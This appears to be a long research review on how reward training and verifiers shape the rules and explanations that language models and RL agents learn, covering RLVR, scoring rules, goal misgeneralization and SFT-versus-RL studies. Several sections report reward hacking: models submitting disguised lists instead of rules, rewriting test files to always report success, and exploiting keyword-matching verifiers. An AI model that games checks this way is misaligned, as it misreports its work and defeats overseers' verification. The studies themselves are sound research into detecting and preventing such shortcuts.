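The main reward depends on how far the solver's accuracy *a* with the rule exceeds a running average *b* for that task. The difference is first divided by a measure of the task's difficulty:

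g = (a − b) / (b^α (1 − b)^(1−α)).

Here α is 0.7 when accuracy improves and 0.3 when it falls, and a floor keeps the divisor from getting too close to zero. The reward is ln(1 + 10|g|), negated if accuracy fell. Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% gives a reward of about 1.8, and raising it from 10% to 35% gives about 2.6.

The second reward measures the solver's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. Training multiplies the main reward by 1 plus half this confidence, so a rule that makes the solver confident earns more if accuracy rises and loses more if accuracy falls.

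Wang and colleagues tested three models on tasks they had kept out of the training. The tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of problems for language models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Untrained, examples only | Untrained, with its own rule | Trained, examples only | Trained, with its own rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.0 | 28.0 | 50.3 | 55.7 |
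| Qwen3-4B | 53.3 | 38.3 | 55.6 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 23.0 | 45.6 | 48.3 |

Replacing the examples with a rule made every model much worse before training and better after it, though only slightly for Llama. Qwen improved on the untrained model with examples by just under 10 percentage points, which Wang and colleagues report as a relative gain of 18%. On tasks like those in training, Qwen's accuracy rose from 29.3% to 64.7%.

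The example rules written by Gemini also do not account for all of the gain. A version of Qwen that had learned only from those examples reached 40.0% on the new tasks. With Qwen3-4B as the solver, rules from the trained four-billion-parameter model worked better than rules from an untrained model eight times its size.

However, the results depend heavily on the settings. Accuracy on new tasks was 53.7% without the confidence reward, 44.7% with the confidence factor at 0.3 instead of 0.5, and 47.0% with it at 0.7. There is no obvious reason why a factor of 0.3 should be worse than no confidence reward when 0.5 is much better. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this pattern, and so part of the gain. Setting α to 0.5 for both improvements and losses reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

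A text can be useful without explaining why it works. When Wang and colleagues removed the general rule from the format, accuracy on new tasks fell to 39.7%, but when they removed the procedure, it fell to 2.7%, so the solver depended more on the procedure than on the rule behind it. This reward cannot distinguish a procedure that follows from a general rule from one that doesn't.

The solver can also work out the rule itself. If the first model copied the three solved problems into its rule, the solver would be in much the same position as a model that sees only the examples, and Qwen gets 53.3% of answers right from the examples alone. In the coin task, a solver that can count would predict new tosses just as well from the list of 1,000 results as from "90% heads". Testing on new cases rules out the list only if the solver can't work out the rule from it.

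Wang and colleagues checked for copying by removing one of the three examples and having the model write the rule again. They scored how much the rule's meaning changed, with 0 meaning no change, and the average score fell from 0.325 before training to 0.087 after it. So the rules depended less on any single example after training. But the score would also fall if the model recognised a familiar type of task and gave a stock rule.

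A rule's usefulness also depends on which model applies it. With larger solvers from the same model family, accuracy stayed near 62% at 8 billion and 32 billion parameters but fell to 51% at 14 billion. A designer who wants general explanations could reward rules that help several different solvers, which would make it harder to earn the reward by exploiting one solver's quirks.

### Paying for honest confidence

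Any probabilities in an explanation should be accurate. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't encourage this, because an answer with a 60% chance of being correct gets the same average reward whether the model gives its probability as 60% or 100%. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed training language models with a proper scoring rule, a score that is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one.

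A simple reward of this kind is

c − (q − c)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it says 60%, but only 0.20 if it says 100%. In general, an honest model that is right with probability *p* earns *p*² on average. It therefore still pays to give the answer most likely to be correct, and in theory the model does not have to sacrifice accuracy for calibration, which is the match between confidence and actual success.

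This doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. Suppose the penalty is instead the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It can do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which earns 0. The logarithmic penalty is the same as the description length L(D|H), apart from the unit. It works well when the data are fixed, but here the model influences what it has to predict, so like the agent in the dark, it can choose something easy to predict.

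When the data are fixed, a scoring rule can reward a probabilistic hypothesis precisely. Suppose the reward for the coin task is minus the squared error on new tosses. "90% heads" then loses an average of 0.09 per toss, "always heads" loses 0.10, and "fair coin" loses 0.25. Counting only correct guesses would give the first two the same score, because both would guess heads every time.

But the score ignores how the hypothesis is written. A rule that states the 90% chance separately for odd and even tosses gets the same score as a rule that states it once. A model can also be well calibrated without having an explanation for its answers. If it has memorized answers to some questions, and its stated confidence matches how often those answers are right, it can get the full reward for calibration without explaining anything.

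### A preference or a better-aimed reward

Knowledge-seeking agents prefer information because their designer built information gain into the quantity they maximise, so their behaviour can't show whether training by reward would have produced the same preference. Much the same is true of *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), which uses no reinforcement learning. Its programs are short because its method selects them by minimum description length, which favours short programs.

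The network in symbolic regression learns from reward, but it shows only the weakest kind of preference. If its designers rewarded equations that fit badly, the same training would presumably teach it to produce those.

Wang and colleagues come closer to a test, because they also examined the trained model when nobody had asked it for a rule. They had Qwen reason in words and answer directly from examples. For every sentence that stated or applied a rule, the reasoning contained about 1.08 sentences reciting an example before training and about 0.67 afterwards. Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the examples for the first stage of training, also classified these sentences, but GPT-5 found a change in the same direction on a smaller sample. The training therefore seems to have strengthened a general routine of looking for rules, as we would expect from Turner's argument. But a trained habit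 would explain this just as well as an explanatory preference would.

The results on simplicity are more informative, because the reward contains no term for it. A model that tended towards simple rules anyway might have produced short ones. GPT-5 rated the trained model's rules above its own on correctness and on transfer to new problems, but below its own on conciseness. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 may have favoured its own style and a small solver may need longer instructions, but it suggests that rewarding a rule for being useful is not enough to make it short.

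## Training experiments on rule-finding with weak and strong checks

A direct way to test how a verifier affects explanations is to train the same model twice, changing only the verifier. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using a task in which a language model has to find a rule. One verifier accepted any output that fitted the examples, while the other rejected outputs that merely listed them.

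### Finding a rule for trains

Each task describes a set of trains, with details such as the colours of their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a minimal logical rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones.

In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But the model could also answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". This answer fits the examples equally well but, like the list of tosses in the coin example, contains no rule.

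A verifier can't just compare the answer with a key, because the same rule can be written in many ways. Designers therefore often apply the answer to the examples and check whether it gives the right directions, which Helff and colleagues call extensional verification. An answer that only lists each example with its direction also passes this check.

Their stricter check is called isomorphic perturbation testing. A program renames every train and car but leaves their properties and relations unchanged. Train 0 becomes t1, and its car becomes c1 but stays red. The program then applies the model's original answer to the renamed trains. The rule about red cars still gives the right directions, but the list fails because it refers to train 0 by its old name. Helff and colleagues count an output as a reward shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The test needs only the output,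 so researchers can also use it on models whose internal workings they can't inspect.

The strong check catches rules that rely on names, but it doesn't measure how short a rule is or test it on new trains. In the two-train example, "a train goes east if it has no blue car" also passes both checks, although it gives a different answer from the red-car rule for a train with only green cars. A model could also describe each eastbound train by the properties of all its cars and join the descriptions with "or". Renaming wouldn't expose this as a list of trains, because it contains no names.

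### One model, two verifiers

Helff and colleagues started both training runs from Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and followed the institute's published RLVR procedure. Each run lasted about 500 steps and took about 48 hours on 64 H100 processors. In both runs, they tracked scores from both checks but used only one for the reward, which had a maximum of 10.

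Under the weak verifier, the scores from the weak and strong checks stayed close until about step 250. The weak check's score then kept rising while the strong check's score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. Under the strong verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

The experiment included only one run for each verifier, at one model size. But the gap grew steadily through the second half of the weak run, so chance variation between the runs seems unlikely to explain it. The experiment is good evidence that training with a weak verifier can lead a model to write lists.

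It also shows that reward can train a model to find rules, but that whether this happens depends on the verifier. A model that can write lists gains from finding a rule only under the strong verifier.

The score on the strong check levelled off in the weak run but didn't fall, which suggests that lists mostly replaced wrong answers rather than rules the model would otherwise have found. Neither run required the model to choose a rule over a list that would have earned more reward. The experiment therefore supports a preference for explanations only in the weakest sense, that a system produces good ones when they earn reward.

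### Shortcuts in released models

Helff and colleagues also tested models that developers had already released. They compared 16 models or settings, running each once on 1,000 tasks. The tasks have 20 levels of difficulty, and the hardest 250 are at levels 16 to 20. In the table, "effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Hardest 250 tasks solved with a rule | Shortcuts in the hardest 250 | Shortcuts in all 1,000 |
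|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The GPT-4 family, the three Ministral models and the chat version of GPT-5 gave no shortcuts at all. Every shortcut came from the eight models or settings that Helff and colleagues class as trained by RLVR. Those eight gave 4,000 answers at levels 1 to 10 and another 4,000 at levels 11 to 20. Helff and colleagues count 40 shortcuts in the easier half and 458 in the harder half, or about 1% and 11%. For GPT-5-mini, they count 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts per 1,000 tasks as effort rises from low to high. (Their detailed results add up to slightly different totals, including 83 instead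 of 84.)

GPT-5-nano produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, but the other models still produced far fewer on easy tasks (4) than on hard ones (128).

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained by RLVR. The survey supports this conclusion less strongly than the training experiment supports an effect of the verifier. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its models, so the researchers had to assume which ones had undergone RLVR. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid logical statements, so these models had fewer chances to pass either check.

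The Olmo models allow a better comparison because their developers publish the training methods. Olmo-3.1 32B had the same kind of training as Olmo-3 32B but more RLVR, and it gave 13 shortcuts while the earlier model gave none. This fits the idea that longer training against rewards makes shortcuts more likely. But Olmo-3 32B and a smaller Olmo-3 model were also trained with RLVR, and neither gave a shortcut in 1,000 tasks. RLVR therefore doesn't always lead to shortcuts, at least not at a rate detectable in this survey.

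### Listing as a fallback

A model might write a list only because it has failed to find a rule. Helff and colleagues suggest this for the larger models, and their results support it. At the five easiest levels, the GPT-5 models they class as RLVR-trained used a rule to solve 99% to 100% of tasks and never gave a shortcut, although a list would have passed the weak check every time.

The effect of reasoning effort also fits. At low effort, GPT-5-mini failed to find a rule for about 230 of the hardest 250 tasks and gave no shortcuts. At medium effort it failed on about 192 and gave 18 shortcuts, and at high effort it failed on about 140 and gave 59. More reasoning therefore led to more rules, but it also made a shortcut more likely when the model found no rule. Perhaps at high effort the model tests its candidate rules and, if none works, submits a list as a shortcut, while at low effort it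 submits an untested guess.

GPT-4o and Olmo-3 32B failed on nearly all of the hardest tasks but never produced a list, so failure alone doesn't explain the lists. Something in the other models' training must have made listing an acceptable answer. It could be reward-tracking, or a trained habit of submitting something that fits the data. A system with an explanatory preference might instead have given its best partial rule or reported that it had found no rule.

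Some of the shortcuts openly list the answers. On one task, GPT-5-mini stated that train 0 was eastbound, and so on up to train 9. GPT-5 wrote something that looked more like a rule, in which a train goes east if it has one of several cars, each identified by name. Helff and colleagues see this rule-like form as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. But the task requires a rule, so a model that has only a list might write it in this form just to follow the instructions.

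All of this evidence comes from one family of tasks, in which every train has a name and the trains are easy to list. Other tasks allow other shortcuts, and several 2026 studies examine when models learn to use them.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a condition for the point at which training starts to do harm. Let *p* be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct one. It falls when

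p · (growth of q) > (1 − q) · (growth of p).

Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 30% of those are wrong. A one-point rise in acceptance would increase correctness by about 0.7 percentage points. If the share of accepted responses that are wrong also rises by two points, that reduces correctness by about 1.2 points. The reward goes up, but the model is correct about half a point less often.

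Two effects influence the share of accepted errors. First, accepted errors gain an advantage from already being common, and this advantage grows with their share. Second, because the same parameters affect all answers, an update that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may either make accepted errors more likely still or hold them back.

The share of accepted responses that are wrong at the start can greatly affect how correctness changes during training. In a simple simulation, correctness improved throughout when that share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined from the beginning when it was 50%.

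In the same paper, a language model with half a billion parameters had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. Before reward training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples, 30% of which showed errors that the verifier would accept. After 20 rounds of reward training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The result shows how large the gap between reward and correctness can be, but not how common such gaps are, because the set-up made the shortcut unusually easy to learn.

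People also can't count on noticing this from the rewards. The paper proves that the record of prompts, responses and rewards would look the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong, because the verifier gives the same rewards either way. A monitor therefore needs other information about correctness. In the digit task, the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the training, which raised correctness to 95.2%. For the trains, the renaming test provides such information automatically.

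The kind of verifier error also matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced different errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. Moderate random errors mainly slowed learning. When the verifier always accepted answers close to the correct one, the models stopped improving at a lower accuracy, because by about step 50 nearly every response earned the reward. A verifier of explanations that accepts an approximate fit could have the same effect, since it stops rewarding improvements once a hypothesis is close enough.

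In other runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", they wrote code-like text and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

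Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse could happen even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at first, so measuring a verifier's error rate before training is not enough. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from the wider literature, arguing that the damage depends mostly on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. They also note that the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

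### Right answers with wrong reasons

Many verifiers check only the final answer, even when the response includes an explanation. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much one can learn about the explanation from such a check. They used programs that allow or block requests according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined each decision.

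A sufficient reason is a set of features that determines a decision regardless of the other features. It is minimal if every feature in it is needed. The researchers asked a model to explain a program's decisions and compared the features it cited with the minimal sufficient reasons. An explanation lost points for omitting features that mattered and for citing features that didn't. In this study, a faithful explanation therefore gives the program's actual reasons, and the score doesn't measure the model's own reasoning.

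Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations in which one was better than the other. They measured selection error, the probability that a verifier scores the worse one higher, counting a tie as half an error. A verifier that checked only the decision had an error of 0.504, no better than chance. Faithful and unfaithful explanations can both state the right decision, so a reward for the final answer alone gives practically no information about which explanation is better.

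They then trained a model with four billion parameters for 150 steps under different verifiers. It started with a faithfulness score of 0.731 on decision programs not seen in training. With the exact score as reward, it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. With a reward for the decision alone, it ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting score. The model already gave the right decision almost every time, so in 137 of that run's 150 steps all its sampled responses earned the same reward and the update was zero.

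A third verifier rewarded explanations for citing enough features to determine the decision, but did not penalize unnecessary ones. The model responded by padding its explanations. In two runs, the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, while faithfulness fell to 0.667 and 0.639. Under the exact score, the average number of cited features fell from 5.3 to 3.9 and from 4.0 to 3.8.

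This is a rare direct result on simplicity. Explanations were more economical when the reward penalized irrelevant reasons and bloated when it didn't. In all ten runs on a second software set-up, the padding reward again led to less faithful explanations than the exact score, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller.

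### Does reward create shortcuts or amplify them?

A shortcut must appear at least once before training can strengthen it, but researchers disagree about how much training strengthens it after that. Some think a trained model mostly repeats errors that the base model already made, while others think training turns rare errors into a dominant strategy.

The best evidence for inheritance comes from programming tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task). Zhang fixed the main predictions and the analysis in advance and ran each version five times for 400 steps. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the models trained with the stronger tests did only 0.20 points better on new tasks, with a 90% interval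 from −0.42 to 0.74.

Wrong programs that passed the weaker tests were about as common in the first training steps as later, and the untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. An inspection of the 2,821 accepted programs that failed the stronger tests confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Training rewarded these errors without making them more common, though Zhang limits this conclusion to small models and short training.

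Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that reward training can strongly amplify cheating learned from a small share of examples. Their models had to combine given numbers into a target number and enter the solution in a file, but could also edit the file that tested it. Of eight models trained directly by reward, two learned to cheat and the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. After reward training, two of these six cheated in 80% to 90% of their attempts at the peak. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the same solutions, hardly cheated.

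The models also cheated in different ways. One that had been fine-tuned on cheating solutions replaced the test with code that always reported success. One that had learned from reward alone changed the target to a number it could reach. A model can therefore learn to cheat without being fine-tuned on cheating solutions, although the pretraining data of both models may have included similar tricks.

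In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a possible explanation for the conflict. They trained a very small network on 64 multiplication questions with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. They kept the number of accepted errors constant and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Because the network uses the same parameters for every question, an answer becomes more likely on all questions when the verifier accepts it on one, and less likely on all when the verifier rejects it on one.

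At the start of training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training with sampled answers cut this to about 2.5% when each wrong answer passed the check on only one question, but raised it to about 79% when the same wrong answer passed on all 64. With exact gradients and a smaller learning rate, it still mattered whether questions shared a wrong answer, but the rise above the starting level was too small to be clear. The effect of sharing disappeared when the researchers gave each question its own copy of the network.

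Zhang's wrong programs were mostly specific to one task, while replacing the test works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues think this may be why Khalifa and colleagues saw amplification and Zhang did not, but they have not tested the idea on language models. Listing the trains also works on every task, so if they are right, it should be amplified too. However, the accepted error in their experiment was always the same answer, whereas each list of trains is different and only the strategy is the same.

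The train experiment doesn't show whether the weak verifier created the habit of listing or amplified an existing one. The gap between the checks was close to zero at first, so lists must have been rare, but the model may have written some. A model that writes a list once in 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of writing none in a survey of 1,000 tasks, but a training run that samples many thousands of responses would almost certainly contain some. Researchers could find out by sampling the model many times on the same tasks before training, as Zhang did.

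## Training experiments on whether learned rules carry over to new cases

The renaming test exposes rules that depend on the names of trains. A rule can also depend on anything else that stays the same throughout training, such as the position of an object or the wording of a prompt. Researchers can detect such rules by changing one of these conditions after training and observing what the system does.

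### Agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent starts at the left end of a level, has to avoid monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

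"Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour either rule. Langosco and colleagues think the agents learned to go right because that rule was easier to learn. A bias towards simple rules can therefore lead a system to the wrong rule, as it did when networks relied on the colour of a digit.

In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 different levels still ran past the coin. It learned to deal with new obstacles but not to look for the coin, because the coin's position never varied. The success rate alone can be misleading. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way.

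In another test, Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. Agents reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The training method uses a second network, the critic, to predict reward. Its predictions were highest just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. So the agents were not simply going wherever their critic predicted the most reward. This fits Turner's argument that training by reward need not produce a system that pursues reward.

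When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. An agent that always runs right would have lost only about 1% of its reward in those conditions, since it gets many of the randomly placed coins by accident. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere.

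But a difference in reward isn't always enough to teach the intended rule. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents later went to that corner even if the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The agents improved as the region grew, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

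### Explanations as a tiebreaker

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, studied agents that had to find the odd one out among four objects. One object might be the only green one, while its shape and texture each matched those of another object, so the agent had to compare all four objects in every respect. Picking the right object earned a reward, so reward alone could in principle teach the task, but agents trained this way learned it only partially in a two-dimensional world and stayed near chance in a three-dimensional one.

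Other agents received the same rewards but also learned to predict explanations, which a program generated during training. After a choice, the explanation might be "Correct, it is uniquely green." These agents solved the task more than 90% of the time in both worlds, and they didn't need explanations after training. Agents that learned to reconstruct the whole image instead of predicting explanations did not do as well, even though the image contains far more information, so the benefit didn't come merely from having more to predict.

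In a further experiment, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents earned the same reward whether they chose by colour, shape or texture. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, which Lampinen and colleagues consider the simplest feature. Agents that had learned to predict explanations mentioning only shape chose by shape more than 85% of the time, and the same was true of texture.

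Explanations also helped agents learn to experiment. In each episode, only one feature determined which choice earned a reward, and the agent had to find out which feature it was. In each of three trials, it could change an object's colour, shape or texture, then see whether choosing the resulting odd one out earned a reward. A final trial, worth ten times as much, tested what it had learned. Agents trained by reward alone never learned the task, while those that also predicted explanations did.

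The odd-one-out tests used only three to five training runs per condition. The results also don't show that reward teaches agents to explain, because the designers supplied the explanations and the agents learned them from a prediction loss, much as a language model learns text. Learning the explanations then gave the agents a better basis for learning from reward.

### Go programs and encircled stones

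Even a very strong program can fail in this way. KataGo, a program that learned Go largely by playing itself, is stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played badly by ordinary standards. In the best-known attack, the opponent slowly surrounds a ring of KataGo's stones, and KataGo does not respond to the threat. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat other Go programs. Such rings are probably rare when strong programs play themselves, so a faulty way of judging them would have reduced KataGo's reward only slightly.

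Go programs' weakness against adversarial opponents has been difficult to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), including training on encirclement positions and using a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three defences. Training on encirclement positions taught the programs about those positions but did not give them a fully general rule.

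### A world whose laws change

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) uses a cellular automaton, a row of 32 cells that are each black or white. At each step the agent flips one cell, and then every cell updates according to a hidden rule that depends only on that cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The agent has 32 steps to turn the whole row white. The rule stays the same during an attempt but may differ in the next one, so a good agent would work out the current rule from how the cells change.

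Pan tested seven kinds of agent, with 20 training runs each. Depending on the kind, agents succeeded in 6.2% to 8.2% of attempts under rules from their training and 3.6% to 5.6% under new rules. A planner that knew the rule, but could consider only a limited number of action sequences, succeeded in 18.7%. Pan also built a program that keeps a list of candidate rules and updates their probabilities after every step. It succeeded in 27.3% of attempts under the training rules and 20.2% under the new ones.

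It's hard to say how much of the drop reflects a failure to generalise. Of the 30 new rules, 22 were chaotic, which may have made the row harder to control. Even the program with the list of candidates lost about a quarter of its success under the new rules, while the trained agents lost 30% to 42%. The agents' low scores under familiar rules are more informative, because they suggest that experience with many different rules did little to teach the agents to infer the current one, even though doing so would have earned more reward.

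### Does imitation memorise and reward generalise?

Language models can also learn a task by imitating finished answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) by changing the task's rules after training. They used Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images.

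In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through a city. It moved by compass direction in training ("north", "southwest") and by relative direction in the test ("left", "slightly right"). In both tasks, the prompt stated which rule applied. The table gives the percentage of card games solved under the new rule and the percentage of correct navigation steps.

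| Task under the new rule | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown in images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown in images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Further training by imitation made the model worse on every test, while training by reward with the same amount of computation made it better. The results were similar when the appearance of the test cases changed. At the start, the model solved 23.6% of games with red suits. After training on black suits, it solved 41.2% of them if it had learned from reward and 13.7% if it had learned by imitation.

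The paper's title goes further than these results. The model trained by reward still failed 85% of the card games under the new rule. It also depended on imitation, because both methods started from a model that had already had some SFT. Without that step, every attempt at reward training on the card game failed, because the base model's rambling answers contained nothing the scorer could reward. Reward training also could not correct a model that had had too much SFT, which kept applying the old rule. During reward training, the model could revise its answers after feedback from the verifier. Its success rate under the new card rule rose by 5.99 percentage points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round.

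### What the imitators had learned

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, investigated why imitation failed, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In their Sokoban test, the prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for "up", and models trained by imitation never solved a puzzle. When the researchers kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names, two models, from the Qwen and Llama families, succeeded in 93% and 90% of cases. The models could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions.

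This rule worked for the training data, where the instructions never changed. Lin and colleagues therefore gave the moves random names in each training example and stated them in the prompt. The success rate with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, still without any reward.

The problem was harder to fix in the card game. Lin and colleagues also trained the models on worked solutions that included the reasoning, instead of on answers alone. The table shows the percentage of games solved under two new rules, with the Qwen model's result before the Llama model's.

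| Training | All face cards count 5 | Jack 11, queen 12, king 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, fixed rule | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Answers, varied rules | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 |
| Worked solutions, fixed rule | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 |
| Worked solutions, varied rules | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 |
| Reward, after brief SFT | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 |

The right-hand column uses the same rule change as Chu and colleagues. Varying the rules in training hardly helped there, perhaps because numbers above 10 still never occurred. Worked solutions made nearly all the difference, and with them imitation did better than reward. (Lin and colleagues report the version of each model with the best average test score, which flatters every method.)

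However, the worked solutions came from a model that had learned the game from reward. The researchers sampled 16 solutions per problem from that model and kept the correct ones. So the comparison shows that a model can learn a general method by imitation once another model has found it, but not that imitation would have found the method.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take up the dispute with larger tests in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve tasks outside mathematics, such as science questions and planning. Reward training raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Training the model to imitate one correct solution per problem gave worse results, but the reward-trained model had also learned from far more text because it made eight attempts at each problem.

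Hou and colleagues found that training by imitation did almost as well as training by reward when both used the same number of correct solutions, about 39,000. Imitation did equally well when they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match the total number of attempts. They suggest that the incorrect attempts helped because many of them contain correct steps. Training on a mixture of 90% solutions from the model trained by reward and 10% from a larger model did better than training by reward.

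They think the larger sets helped because those sets contained more of the uncommon methods. Another language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, most of them uncommon. Models trained on larger sets used the uncommon methods more often on tasks outside mathematics, and solved more questions with them.

Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem about a very simple model in which each question has several correct answers, each reached by a different method. Imitation learns the methods in proportion to their frequency in the data, so it fails on new questions that require a rare one, whereas reward training learns all the methods equally and succeeds on those questions. But the model starts out equally likely to use each method, unlike the policy that initially favoured the list of tosses. The theorem therefore doesn't show that reward training will preserve a method that the base model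 seldom uses.

Imitation can also teach a model skills beyond those in its examples. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on short texts combining up to three language skills became better at combining four or five skills that were not in the examples. The contrast in Chu and colleagues' title therefore looks too simple. The examples a model learns from seem to matter more than whether it learns by imitation or reward, although reward training has a practical advantage because the model produces many examples itself.

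### Can reward take a model beyond its base model?

If reward mostly strengthens what a model already produces, it may not teach the model to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. The model makes *k* attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt passes the verifier. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem is

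1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model solves in 2% of attempts adds little to pass@1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers it on B to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but the average pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50% because the trained model never solves B.

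Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, models trained by RLVR did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RLVR-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes models more likely to find solutions that the base model could already reach, and that it narrows the range of problems they can solve. By contrast, they found that training on solutions from a stronger model can widen this range.

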